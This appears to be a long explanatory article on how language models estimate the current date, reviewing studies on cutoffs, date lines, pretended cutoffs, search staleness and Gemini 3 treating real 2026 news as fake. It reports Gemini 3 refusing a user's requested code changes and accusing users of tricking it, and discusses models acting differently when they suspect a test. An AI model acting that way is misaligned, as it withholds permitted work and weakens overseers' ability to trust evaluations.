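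The most probable year isn't always the best guess, because guessing too early and guessing too late can have different costs. Suppose that each month too early costs *a* and each month too late costs *b*. The expected cost is lowest for the date that has a probability of a/(a + b) of being the present or later than the present. For Claude Sonnet 4, this gives the following dates:

| Relative cost | Constant use for 24 months | Exponential decline, mean of 9 months |
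|---|---|---|
| Too early and too late cost the same | May 2026 | November 2025 |
| Too early costs twice as much | September 2026 | March 2026 |

For questions about current facts, guessing a date that is too early seems worse than guessing one that is too late. A model that assumes too early a date may present old information as current or deny an event that really happened. A model that assumes too late a date has the same information, but it is more likely to add an unnecessary warning or run an unnecessary search. For schedules and deadlines, the two errors are closer to equally harmful, because telling someone that an open deadline has passed can do as much harm as telling them that a missed one is still ahead.

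Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that Claude 4.6's prompt had to state that Donald Trump was the current president, partly because of the model's cutoff. A statement like that corrects only one fact, but a model that allowed for the time since its cutoff would have reason to be careful about every office-holder.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 3 システムプロンプト* (July 2024) already included the instruction to answer as a well-informed person from the cutoff month would.

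Later prompts add instructions about events after the cutoff. Without search, Claude Opus 4.7 should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after January 2026. If a user asks who holds an office, it should give the latest name it has, say it may be out of date and suggest turning on web search. It should mention its cutoff only when relevant. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 tells the model to search without asking permission and to take particular care over deaths, elections and major incidents.

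These are sensible rules for handling old knowledge, and a chatbot that followed them would not have told a user that the capture of Maduro "didn't happen". But the rules rely on software to fill in the current date and give no method for estimating it.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives more general advice. It lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from factual errors, which favours an estimate with a caveat over a confident year. OpenAI also seems to give its models the date. According to the forum thread about GPT-5.4, the built-in prompt includes the current date even for API requests. Some developers dislike this, and one thread is titled *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*.

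## Does putting the date in the prompt solve the problem?

Putting the date in the prompt solves part of the problem. A model given the date can name the right day and has what it needs to work out someone's age or whether a deadline has passed. It is less reliable at choosing the fact that was correct on that date, and it often includes later events.

### Where the date line comes from

Software outside the model reads a clock and writes a line such as "The current date is 7 October 2026" into the context, which the model receives as ordinary text. Anthropic's apps do this at the start of each conversation.

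When someone runs an open model on their own computer, the date line may come from a chat template, a short program that arranges the system prompt and messages in the format the model expects. The template can take the date from the computer's clock, from the developer, or from a default that its author typed in. A typed-in default is wrong from the next day on, and the model can't tell this from the date line alone.

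An API request doesn't include the date unless the developer or the provider adds it. Without it, the model uses the year it learned in training or an estimate.

A correct date line can also become outdated. If a user starts a conversation on Monday and returns on Thursday to ask the model to book a restaurant table for "tomorrow", the model will book Tuesday if the app still has Monday's date in the context. Updating the line fixes this request but may cause the model to misread earlier messages. If the user mentioned "tomorrow's meeting" on Monday, the meeting would now appear to be on Friday. The model needs a timestamp on each message to read both correctly.

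The date in the prompt can be wrong from the start if the user is in a different time zone from the clock that supplied it. When it is 23:30 on 31 December in London, it is already 08:30 on 1 January in Tokyo, so a date from a London clock would give a user in Tokyo the wrong day, month and year. Adding the time and time zone helps only if the software also has the user's location.

### Repeating the date and using it

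A model that answers "2026" after reading that it is 2026 may only have copied the number. If it is using the date, its answers to other questions should change too. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, a line giving the year nearly always changed the year that one small model named, but hardly ever made its verb tenses match that year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied that 2027 was next year even though it had the date.

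Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, tested whether models can use a date they have to work out. They took 3,000 questions about old news, each ending with a year, and replaced the year with a phrase such as "5 years ago". To set the number of years, they counted back from the answer to "What year do we have?", apparently each model's own answer, so the phrase should have led the model to the right year. They also checked that all six models could identify which year was five years ago.

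The models still got wrong between 28% and 50% of the questions they had answered correctly when the question gave the year. The table compares these error rates with those when the researchers removed the date altogether.

| Model | Correct answers lost with "5 years ago" | Correct answers lost with no date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.9% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4 | 29.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 41.0% | 48.9% |
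| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 48.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B did no better with the relative date than with no date. Models sometimes change their answers when the wording changes, which probably explains some of the losses in both columns. But the models often failed to do the subtraction as a step towards recalling a fact, even though they could do it when asked. It would probably help if they wrote out the year before answering, because the context would then contain it in the form that works best.

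### Choosing the newest answer

Training text contains many answers to a question such as who runs a certain company, each correct for a while. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) investigated which answer a model gives when the question has no date. They built 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables, which also supplied the answers. Of the 200 examples the researchers checked by hand, 92.5% were correct.

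The researchers compared each model's answers with the correct answers for each year, scoring the overlap in words from 0 to 100. Llama 2 70B, whose training data ran to September 2022, scored highest against the answers for 2019. They suggest that the training text covers recent years too thinly.

They then tried to move the model towards a later year:

- For prompting, they added "as of year 2022, the answer is" (or the same with 2021) to the question, and put five example questions in front with answers that were correct for that year.
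- For fine-tuning, they trained the model on 5,000 questions with the target year's answers but no mention of the year. They chose questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly for that year, so that training would bring out old knowledge more than it added new facts.

| Llama 2 70B | Score on 2021 answers | Score on 2022 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 19.8 | 17.2 |
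| Prompting for that year | 25.9 | 27.4 |
| Fine-tuning for that year | 29.2 | 27.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works better than prompting. Their results clearly support this for 2021, but for 2022 the difference is only half a point. Fine-tuning on answers from random years did not have the same effect, so the gain came from the choice of year and not from practice at answering questions. But a model fine-tuned for 2022 will need fine-tuning again for 2023, whereas software can update the date in a prompt every day.

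In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) later looked at why a date helps. They collected 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another in a role such as head of government or chief executive, and tested four open models with at most 8 billion weights, before any post-training. Without a date, the models preferred the earlier office-holder in 53% to 54% of cases. To set aside cases in which a model had probably never learned the later name, the researchers picked out those in which adding a date switched its preference from the earlier name to the later one. These made up between 4% and 10% of the cases in which the model could produce the later name.

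In this group, a date at the start of the question led models to give the later name 61% to 81% of the time. The researchers had selected these cases partly because a date helped, so the result is weak evidence of how often a date helps in general. On average, the date made each token of the later name only about 9% to 20% more likely.

They also copied a single activation from a run with the date into a run without it, much as van Adrichem and colleagues did for verb tenses. At the best layer, near the end of the network, this switched the answer in 72% to 85% of the selected cases. The model evidently had both names available, and the date changed which one it gave.

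Both studies put the date in the question itself. A date line in a system prompt may be thousands of words away from the question, with nothing to connect the two, so it probably works less well than the dates in these studies did.

### Telling a model that it is an earlier year

Giving a model a past date tests whether the date can also keep out later knowledge, which would be useful to forecasters. An economist can test an ordinary statistical model by fitting it to data up to 2010 and checking how well it predicts 2011. A language model trained in 2025 has already seen text about 2011, and training a new one for every year would cost far too much. Telling the model to ignore everything after 2010 would be a cheap alternative if it worked.

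In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used prompts to tell GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B that their memory ended on 31 December of a certain year and that they must answer as if they had never learned anything later. The researchers asked three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Pretended cutoff | Expected answer | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
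| Facts that changed | Who is the US president? | 2022 | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| Words that changed meaning | What does "TikTok" mean? | About 2010 | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| Indirect effects of later events | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics? | 2018 | 2020 | 19.2% |

The Olympics question is hard because it doesn't mention the pandemic, which nobody could have foreseen in 2018 and which delayed the Games to 2021. The model has to ignore the pandemic and everything that followed from it, including the 2021 date, which it has read many times.

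Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3. On both the factual and indirect questions, a model succeeded if it switched to the other of two options after reading the instruction. Some models may have switched for other reasons, so the rates could be a little too high.

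Simply asking a model to think step by step can have the opposite effect. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that it cut GPT-4o's success on the indirect questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suggest that the model brings up later events as it reasons and then relies on them. Asking it to state its pretended cutoff before answering raised its success to 64.6%. Repeating the date is not the same as using it, but a model seems to use the date more when it has just written it down. (These rates are not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because the later study kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff.)

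Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events, some from the thirteenth century, had ever occurred. The pretended cutoff was the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, so the right answer was always no. With the basic instruction, the model got 72% right overall, 75% when the cutoff was nine years before the event and 67% when it was the same year. Naming a battle in the question suggests that it took place, which may have made the test harder. The average rose to 90% when the model first stated the cutoff and recalled a relevant fact from before it.

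Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, likewise found that GPT, Gemini and Claude models reveal later knowledge more often when the pretended date is close to the event, across several styles of prompt. But not all of their questions are sound. One asks a model to assume that it is 28 January 2012 and say when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground. That happened on 13 January, so a correct answer would not reveal knowledge of the future.

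### The fake date tests

Two economists at the Bank of Russia found a way to detect forbidden knowledge without deciding what the right forecast would have been. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, whose views are not the bank's official position, gave models the same economic figures under two different dates. A pair of prompts works like this:

1. The first says that today is 15 May 2005. It gives the interest rate set by the US central bank (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%), and asks for the interest rate a year later.
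2. The second gives the same three figures but says that today is 15 February 2030.
3. Both tell the model not to use any knowledge of the world after 15 May 2002, apart from the figures in the prompt.

A model that follows the instruction should give similar forecasts in both cases, because the knowledge it is allowed to use ends well before either date. If the forecasts differ, the model has probably used something it knows about 2005.

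The researchers did this for 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025 and for forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. They collected 100 forecasts from each prompt. All three models they tested (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed for all three quantities, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. With the figures for November 2008, every model gave lower forecasts under the real date than under the 2030 date, mostly because it took the figures as the start of a recession. With the figures for May 2021, every model forecast higher growth under the real date because it recognised the recovery from COVID-19, although the instruction ruled out any knowledge after May 2018. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations often mentioned no forbidden event and would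 have seemed reasonable without the comparison with 2030.

A second test allows knowledge up to the forecast date, so a model can use what it knows about early 2005. The models failed this test too. Eliseev and Seleznev argue that a difference in this test would matter even if no later knowledge had leaked. A model is trained on detailed accounts of 2005 but no accounts of the years after its release, so its accuracy on past dates may be a poor guide to its accuracy in real use.

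The models might also react to dates for some harmless reason, so the researchers compared forecasts for a range of future dates, about which the models could know nothing. Most of the differences were much smaller than those between the real and fake dates, but some of Qwen3's were about as large. The study tested no reasoning models and used one style of prompt, so other models might pass. The results are still strong evidence against trusting these three models' forecasts of the past.

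The failures show that a date line can have a large effect without having the intended one. Changing only the date changed the forecasts. The date seems to have prompted the models to recall whatever the training text contained about that time, despite the instruction to disregard later events. In ordinary use, the date line gives a day after the training text ends, so it is more like 2030 than 2005, and the model has few facts about that time to recall.

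A model could still use such a date to recognise that its knowledge doesn't extend that far. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) asked models who would hold various positions on a date in 2050 and counted "Unknown" as correct. GPT-4o got 99% right and Llama 3 70B only 29%. A date one year after the cutoff would be a harder test, because the last office-holder the model has read about may well still hold the position.

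### Drifting back to the present

Users often give a date once in a conversation and assume it still applies to later questions. Someone might ask who was the UK's prime minister in 2012, and then who was deputy prime minister at that time. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) introduces *ChronoScope*, a benchmark of 1,469,628 chains of questions like these, generated from the database Wikidata. The chains have 2 to 11 questions, and most have 2.

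The researchers looked at questions whose correct answer for the period differed from the 2025 answer. They counted how often a model gave the 2025 answer, and called this drift. They tested each model with the earlier questions and correct answers in its context, with the earlier questions and its own answers, and with no earlier conversation.

| Model | Drift with correct earlier answers | Drift with its own earlier answers | Drift with no earlier conversation |
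|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 16.3% | 21.5% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.7% | 25.4% | 32.8% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 22.6% | 28.4% | 34.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

The last column is a baseline, since a model given only "Who was the deputy prime minister at that time?" has no information about which time the user means. The earlier conversation reduced ChatGPT-4's drift from 29% to 16%, so the model used the period, but not consistently. Rewording 10,000 of the chains barely changed accuracy, although drift rose for some models.

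Drift is a different fault from lacking today's date. When a conversation is about 2012 and the user asks who was deputy prime minister, the model has to keep to 2012, whatever the current year is. A correct date line would not help with this, and might make drift worse by adding a second date to the context. In the informal test of GPT-4.1 with questions about "December", the model made the opposite error and chose a distant period that nobody had mentioned. In both cases the model answered for a different time from the one the user had in mind.

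Most of the open models' mistakes must have had causes other than drift, including simple lack of knowledge, although Atri and colleagues call drift the dominant error. In their tests, even with correct earlier answers, these models drifted on only 2% to 8% of the questions where drift was possible, and answered fewer than a third of all questions correctly.

The same point may explain why the commercial models drifted more. The researchers suggest that stronger knowledge of the present is harder to override. But a model can only drift to the 2025 answer if it knows it, and small models often may not. The benchmark also misses some drift. A model whose knowledge ends in 2021 may drift to the 2021 office-holder, which the benchmark counts as an ordinary mistake if someone else held the office in 2025.

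### When the context contains facts from another time

A model may follow a passage about a different time even when the question gives a clear date. Zhu and colleagues asked, for example, who was president of the United States on 11 July 2007, and supplied a paragraph about Donald Trump's election in November 2024. The paragraph was accurate but irrelevant, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in training. The table shows how often four models answered such questions correctly.

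| Model | No paragraph | Paragraph about a later time, with dates | Same paragraph without dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 27% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | 48% | 10% | 8% |

The effect varied greatly between models. Llama 3.1 70B lost only a few points, but Phi-4 took its answer from the paragraph 78% of the time, even though the date in the question ruled that answer out. Across five models, the researchers report an average drop of 48% when the paragraph came from after the date in the question, but only 18% when the question was about the present and the paragraph was out of date.

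Dates in the paragraph helped, especially for GPT-4o, which took its answer from the paragraph 15% of the time when it contained dates and 40% of the time when it didn't. Dating both the question and the passage therefore helps a model judge whether the passage applies to the relevant time. Even with dates in the paragraph, Qwen2.5-72B took its answer from the paragraph 64% of the time.

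## What does search add, and why do models sometimes disbelieve it?

Search gives a model text newer than its training data, and the present can be no earlier than the dates in that text. But a model may not search when it should, may rely on an old page, or may keep an outdated answer after reading the right one. Google's Gemini 3 sometimes treated real news as fake because it came from a year the model took to be in the future.

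### What search results show about the date

If a model with no date in its context searches the news and finds a report published on 12 February 2026, the current date can be no earlier than that, but it could be much later.

A search can give a model a closer estimate of the present date than a log file can, because the model can choose what to look for. The newest page about a medieval church may be three years old, but the newest weather forecast for London is probably from today. If the search service returns fresh pages, a model that finds a forecast for 12 February can infer that today is probably 12 February or soon after.

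Search services often answer from saved copies rather than live pages. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested this on 90 public pages that change often. Anthropic's service had fetched 65% of them more than an hour before the question. The paper classed 20 pages as out of date. A control comparison that should always have matched failed for only three.

A delay of an hour or so hardly affects an estimate of the date, though it can make an answer about a share price or a live score wrong. Anthropic's replies also include when the service fetched each page, which is often a tighter lower bound on the current date than the date on the page. The other services in the study gave no fetch times, so the researchers couldn't reliably tell an outdated answer from one that was wrong for another reason.

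### Deciding whether to search

Many chatbots let the model decide whether a question needs a search. ChatGPT probably denied Maduro's capture because it decided not to search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites a study by Sahil Kale in which four models searched for between 87.5% and 93.9% of the questions that needed it. The questions they didn't search for probably included some about facts that seemed too settled to check.

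*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduced fact-duration prediction, which means estimating how long a fact stays true, as a way to make this decision. For example, the fact that the last Summer Olympics took place in Athens has a duration of four years.

Call the duration d, and call the time between the model's training date and the question m. Zhang and Choi trained a system to give a probability to each of 13 possible durations. They then lowered the model's confidence in its answer by the probability that the fact had already expired:

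adjusted confidence = original confidence × (1 − P(d ≤ m))

The paper's formula leaves out the "1 −", but its worked example includes it. In that example, a model trained in 2018 answers two questions in 2021, so m is three years.

| Question | Original confidence | Probability that the answer has changed | Adjusted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the tallest building in the world? | 90% | 5% | 85% |
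| Who sang the American anthem at the Super Bowl? | 80% | 90% | 8% |

The model can answer the first question from memory but should look up the second. Zhang and Choi tested a simple rule on 322 questions, about half of which had new answers by 2021. The model searched whenever the fact was at least 50% likely to have changed. With this rule, it searched for 45.7% of the questions and answered 20.5% correctly, compared with 17.4% when it never searched and 19.6% when it always did. The lead over always searching is only about three questions, so the clearer benefit is that the model did as well with fewer than half the searches.

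The method depends on knowing the date, because m is the time from training until now. If a model assumes that it is still 2018, it takes m to be zero, so no fact seems to have had time to expire and the rule never triggers a search. A model that assumes too early a date will therefore check too little, even if it judges well how long facts last.

Zhang and Choi also point out that their system doesn't account for when a fact began. Suppose an official with a four-year term had served three years when the model's training ended. Two years later the term is over, but the system compares the four-year term with the two years since training and treats the official as probably still in office. Some facts also change earlier than expected.

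A model could avoid these mistakes by treating every fact as doubtful, but it would then also withhold answers that are still correct. When Zhang and Choi put the same kind of questions to GPT-4 without search, it declined to answer 86% of them, including 79% of those whose answers had not changed.

Turning search on doesn't guarantee a current answer. In an informal test from September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* put five questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On one of them, Claude named the iPhone 17 even though it had search turned on, while the other two named the newer iPhone 18 Pro. This is only one answer, and Claude may have answered from memory or found an old page.

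### What goes into the query

A model can also put an outdated assumption into its search query. If it assumes the year is 2024 and searches for "latest inflation figures 2024", it will find pages from 2024, which then seem to confirm the year.

A developer reported in *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that Gemini 2.5 Flash kept returning results from 2024 and said the 2025 Super Bowl had not happened yet. The cause could have been the wording of the search queries or old saved pages. Another user suggested adding the current date to the system instructions.

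To address the same problem with Gemini 3 Flash, Google suggests telling the model to follow the supplied date and year when it writes search queries, and adding "Remember it is 2026 this year," according to a copy of the advice on the website Tabbit. Software has to update that sentence every January, or it will give the model the wrong year.

An outdated name in a search query can skew the results, just as an outdated year can. Walters and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, that it was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched PayPal's own website for "Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership". It got 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an old article on the site. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March. A search for "PayPal CEO" would have been less likely to favour pages about Chriss.

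### Old pages among the results

The PayPal question was one of many in the study. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. They tested Luna and five open models, one of them in two settings. Every prompt included the date.

Luna got 93.5% of its answers to open questions right when it used its own search tool, up from 23% without search. But in 54% of its searches, it opened no page and relied on snippets, the short extracts that appear with each result.

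To compare the models fairly, the researchers then gave all of them the same ten search results for each question. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For open models answering sports questions, the rates were 20.2% and 2.1%.

Part of this difference may come from the models themselves, because the weakest, Qwen3-8B, also most often opened nothing. But the sports snippets were hard to use. They contained the player's new club for 72% of the facts and the old club for 70%, so a model often saw both names and had to work out which was more recent.

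Sometimes the wording of a stored fact doesn't show whether it is still current. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) studies programs that store facts for an AI system to look up later. Its tests use old and current versions of a fact that are identical except for the value that changed, so only the order in which they arrived shows which is current. An earlier version of one test labelled the old facts as outdated. Removing the label cut the accuracy of ordinary retrieval methods, which had been relying on it, by up to 14 percentage points.

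Fact duration can also help here if the model compares it with the age of the page instead of the age of its training data. A three-year-old page is probably recent enough to identify the world's tallest building, but not a footballer's current club. Zhang and Choi used fact duration to choose between answers from a 2018 and a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. Using the newer copy for only 45% of the questions, they got 19.3% right, compared with 19.6% when they used it for every question.

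### When the right page isn't enough

A model may also read a current page and still give the old answer. Walters and colleagues tested three models on 50 false claims that an athlete still played for a former club. The table shows how often each model accepted them. The number of replies varies because some were empty.

| Model | No search | Ten search results | Current page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
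| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma seems to have failed mainly because it didn't open pages. It opened none in any of its 14 failures with search, and it made no mistakes when the page was already in the prompt.

Qwen3-8B, by contrast, almost never accepted the old club without search but did so in a third of cases with it, so memory alone can't explain these mistakes. The old club's name in the snippets probably misled it. Even the athlete's current page led to eight mistakes, perhaps because such pages also mention former clubs.

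The researchers also used two methods that translate the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words. In the failures of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, the new club ranked above the old one in some of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The page therefore had some effect on these models even when they got the answer wrong. In Gemma's failures, the old club was ahead from the start.

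This looks like memory overriding the evidence, but the prompts also stated that the athlete played for the old club, so the conflict may have been partly between two pieces of text in the context. The researchers also only observed the scores and did not change anything inside the models to test what caused the final answer.

Repeating the prompt helps a little. In a harder task, the models had to find one outdated line in a list of otherwise true statements. When the researchers repeated the whole prompt, including the date, after each page a model opened, the models corrected 41 of 157 earlier failures.

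### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Gemini 3 what year it was on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released the model. According to BusinessGhana, the model's pre-training data ran only through 2024, and it replied that he was trying to trick it.

Karpathy showed Gemini 3 news articles, images and Google search results from 2025. The model called them AI-made fakes and described supposed signs of forgery. In posts quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". It also argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated.

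He then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model checked the headlines he had shown it, including one about the delay of the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and accepted that they were true. It wrote, "My internal clock was wrong," although it has no such clock, and apologised for accusing him of deceiving it.

Search doesn't always solve the problem. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (February 2026), Jeff Kaufman described a similar case with search on. Gemini 3 shows users summaries of the reasoning it writes before an answer. Kaufman, who used the model at work, found that the summaries often showed it treating real search results as fiction.

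| Question | How the reasoning summary treated the evidence |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | News from 2026 looked like "alternate reality or satire" |
| Which language models are at the frontier? | GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real, were "fictional projections" |
| Did the vice president host an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*? | The results were "almost certainly simulated", perhaps as a test |
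| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | The user might want predictions or fiction, or the system clock might be wrong |

For the third question, the context contained the correct date, 12 February 2026. The summary listed that date as further evidence of a test, so the line meant to give the model the date increased its suspicion.

Kaufman reports that the final answers were nearly always reasonable. For example, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth as head of the Department of War. Its written reasoning often ended with a plan to answer as if the search results were true, which produces the right answer but wastes time. These are one user's examples, and a summary of the model's reasoning may not reflect everything that determined the answer.

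Other users got worse results. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a thread on Google's forum, raoul describes giving the model a picture of a log with a date in 2026. The model mistook the date for a bug and tried to fix it, then would not make the changes raoul had asked for.

### Google's response and later models

Google does not appear to have published a formal explanation. A reply to raoul called the problem a known issue and suggested stating the date in the prompt or waiting for an update, but the thread doesn't show whether the person who replied works for Google. In another thread, *Gemini lives in 2024*, Spaceaveiro complained that the model couldn't find recent events. A reply advised turning on search, but Spaceaveiro had a free account and search was only for paying customers.

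According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, the model may go back to what it learned in training if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by claiming that crabs have never existed. The guide recommends telling the model that the supplied text is the only source of truth. With that instruction, the model would accept forged text as readily as this year's news.

The problem is older than Gemini 3. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user shared a picture from a security camera, and the model replied that the year on it was wrong. The user eventually got it to agree that the picture came from the future, but not that its own date was wrong. Others in the thread found that the same model gave the right date in the Gemini app, where it has tools.

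The problem may also have continued after the first version of Gemini 3. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool describes asking the model to prepare a website. The model added links that didn't exist, then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. The Gemini app gave the same user working links. There seem to be no controlled tests of whether later Gemini models still do this.

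### Why more news doesn't settle it

Calling real news fake seems irrational, but it can follow from sound reasoning with bad starting assumptions. Suppose that a model trained on text up to 2024 considers three possibilities:

- It is still 2024, and nobody has made anything up.
- It is later than 2024, and the news pages are real.
- Someone has staged the pages as a trick or a test.

News from 2026 rules out the first possibility, because such pages could not exist in 2024 unless someone had invented them. To choose between the other two, the model can use Bayes' theorem in the form of odds:

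new odds of real to staged = old odds × P(pages if real) / P(pages if staged)

A competent forger would produce pages that look just like real ones, so the two probabilities in the fraction are equal and the odds stay the same no matter how many articles the search returns. The answer then depends entirely on the starting odds. The table shows three illustrative sets of starting assumptions.

| Starting assumptions (still 2024, later and real, staged) | Real, after seeing the pages | Staged, after seeing the pages |
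|---|---|---|
| 94%, 5%, 1% | 83% | 17% |
| 98.5%, 0.5%, 1% | 33% | 67% |
| 1%, 89%, 10% | 90% | 10% |

In the first two rows, the model is almost sure that it is 2024, and a small change in the assumptions reverses its conclusion. Under the second set of assumptions, a model would call Karpathy's evidence fake no matter how much he supplied.

The third row is closer to what a model should assume, since people nearly always use a model after its training text ends. With that assumption, a model can give staged pages a probability of 10%, ten times the figure in the other rows, and still conclude that the pages are probably real.

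A better starting assumption also separates whether the articles are real from what year it is, two questions that Gemini seems to have treated as one. Even if every article Karpathy showed the model had been fake, the year would probably still have been 2025 or later. A developer testing a model in 2026 may give it invented news, but the test still takes place in 2026. Evidence of a trick or a test is therefore no reason for the model to return to assuming it is 2024.

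### What could separate real pages from staged ones?

Evidence that pages are real has to be more likely if they are real than if someone staged them. One kind comes from a source the suspected forger doesn't control. A user can easily paste a fake article into a chat but can't easily change what a search tool returns, which may be why Gemini 3 accepted Karpathy's headlines once it could search. But a developer can also control the search tool, so search results do much less to rule out the possibility that the model is being tested, which is what models suspected in some of Kaufman's examples.

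A model can also search for details that a forger would not have prepared, such as last night's weather in a small town, the score in a minor league match or a museum's opening hours, and check whether different sites agree. Suppose that real search results would nearly always pass such checks but staged ones would pass only a tenth of the time. Passing would then raise the odds that the results are real about tenfold, and the 33% in the second row would become about 83%.

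Some claims are easy to check but hard to invent. If the model has memorised a large number that nobody had factorised before its cutoff, and a web page gives the factors, the model can multiply them to see whether they produce that number. If they do, that is good evidence that time has passed since the cutoff, though not of how much.

Surprising news in search results is weaker evidence that the results were faked than it may seem. Any particular surprising event is unlikely in advance, but two years of real news will contain many of them. Someone who wanted fake results to be believed might well choose less surprising stories.

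### Possible causes

Nobody outside Google can easily check why Gemini 3 was so suspicious, and the explanations so far are guesses. One is that its training included many tasks that were artificial or set in the past. If most prompts that mentioned a date later than its training text were simulations, the model could have learned to treat such dates as a sign of a simulation. Tasks set in 2024 could also have trained it to treat 2024 as the present.

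Another possible cause is training models to reject false premises. Developers want a model to object when a user states something untrue, but true news from after the cutoff can look much like a false claim to the model. A reader commenting on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggested a related cause, which is training models to resist prompt injection. These attacks hide instructions in text the model reads, often along with a strange story about the model's situation. Training a model to distrust such stories could also make it distrust real news that seems strange.

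To help decide between these explanations, researchers could show the model equally surprising reports, some dated before its training cutoff and some after. If the model is generally cautious about false claims, it should doubt both kinds, but if it has learned that late dates mean a simulation, it should doubt mainly the later ones.

The cause matters for safety testing as well as accuracy. A model that mistakes today's date for a sign of a test may behave differently from one that treats the situation as real, so its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside one.

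Another reader proposed telling models during training that their knowledge will one day be months out of date. They would then find search results about as surprising as a person would find the news after months in a cave. This would correct their starting assumptions without requiring them to accept every page they read as true.

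## Can a model tell how much time has passed?

A model can work out how much time has passed only if something in its context shows it, such as timestamps on two messages. It has no clock of its own, and no computation runs between one message and the next. Even when the context contains timestamps, models often answer as if no time had passed.

A model can't work out how much time has passed between messages from only a date line at the start of the conversation. If a user writes "I've just taken a painkiller" and later asks about taking another, a model without message times gets the same text whether ten minutes or six hours have passed, although the right answers are different.

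### Tokens and seconds

While a model writes an answer, its text grows token by token, but nothing tells it how long each token takes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, distinguish token time, which counts tokens, from wall-clock time, which an ordinary clock measures. A simple formula connects the two:

wall-clock time = number of tokens × seconds per token

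A model that generates 50 tokens a second takes 10 seconds to write a 500-token answer. At 200 tokens a second, the same answer takes 2.5 seconds. The text is identical in both cases, so a model can't calculate a duration from a token count without its generation speed.

How fast a model generates text depends on equipment the model has no information about. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an API with network delays, or 20 seconds on a home computer. Some companies also offer the same model at more than one speed.

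The length of the user's messages is an even worse guide to elapsed time. A person may think for ten minutes before typing six words, or paste in a whole report in a second. If the user goes to bed and comes back in the morning, the hours in between add no tokens.

### Which reply took longer to write?

Wang and colleagues propose that models nevertheless use the length of a text to judge how much time has passed. They call this the Token-Time Hypothesis, and they tested it in three experiments.

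The first experiment used 300 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, each with two replies of very different lengths. Six open models had to say which reply had taken longer to generate. Some versions also included the number of tokens, or a log of when each reply started and finished. Others included a misleading log that gave the longer reply the shorter time. The correct answer was then the shorter reply, since a log of actual times is better evidence than length. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

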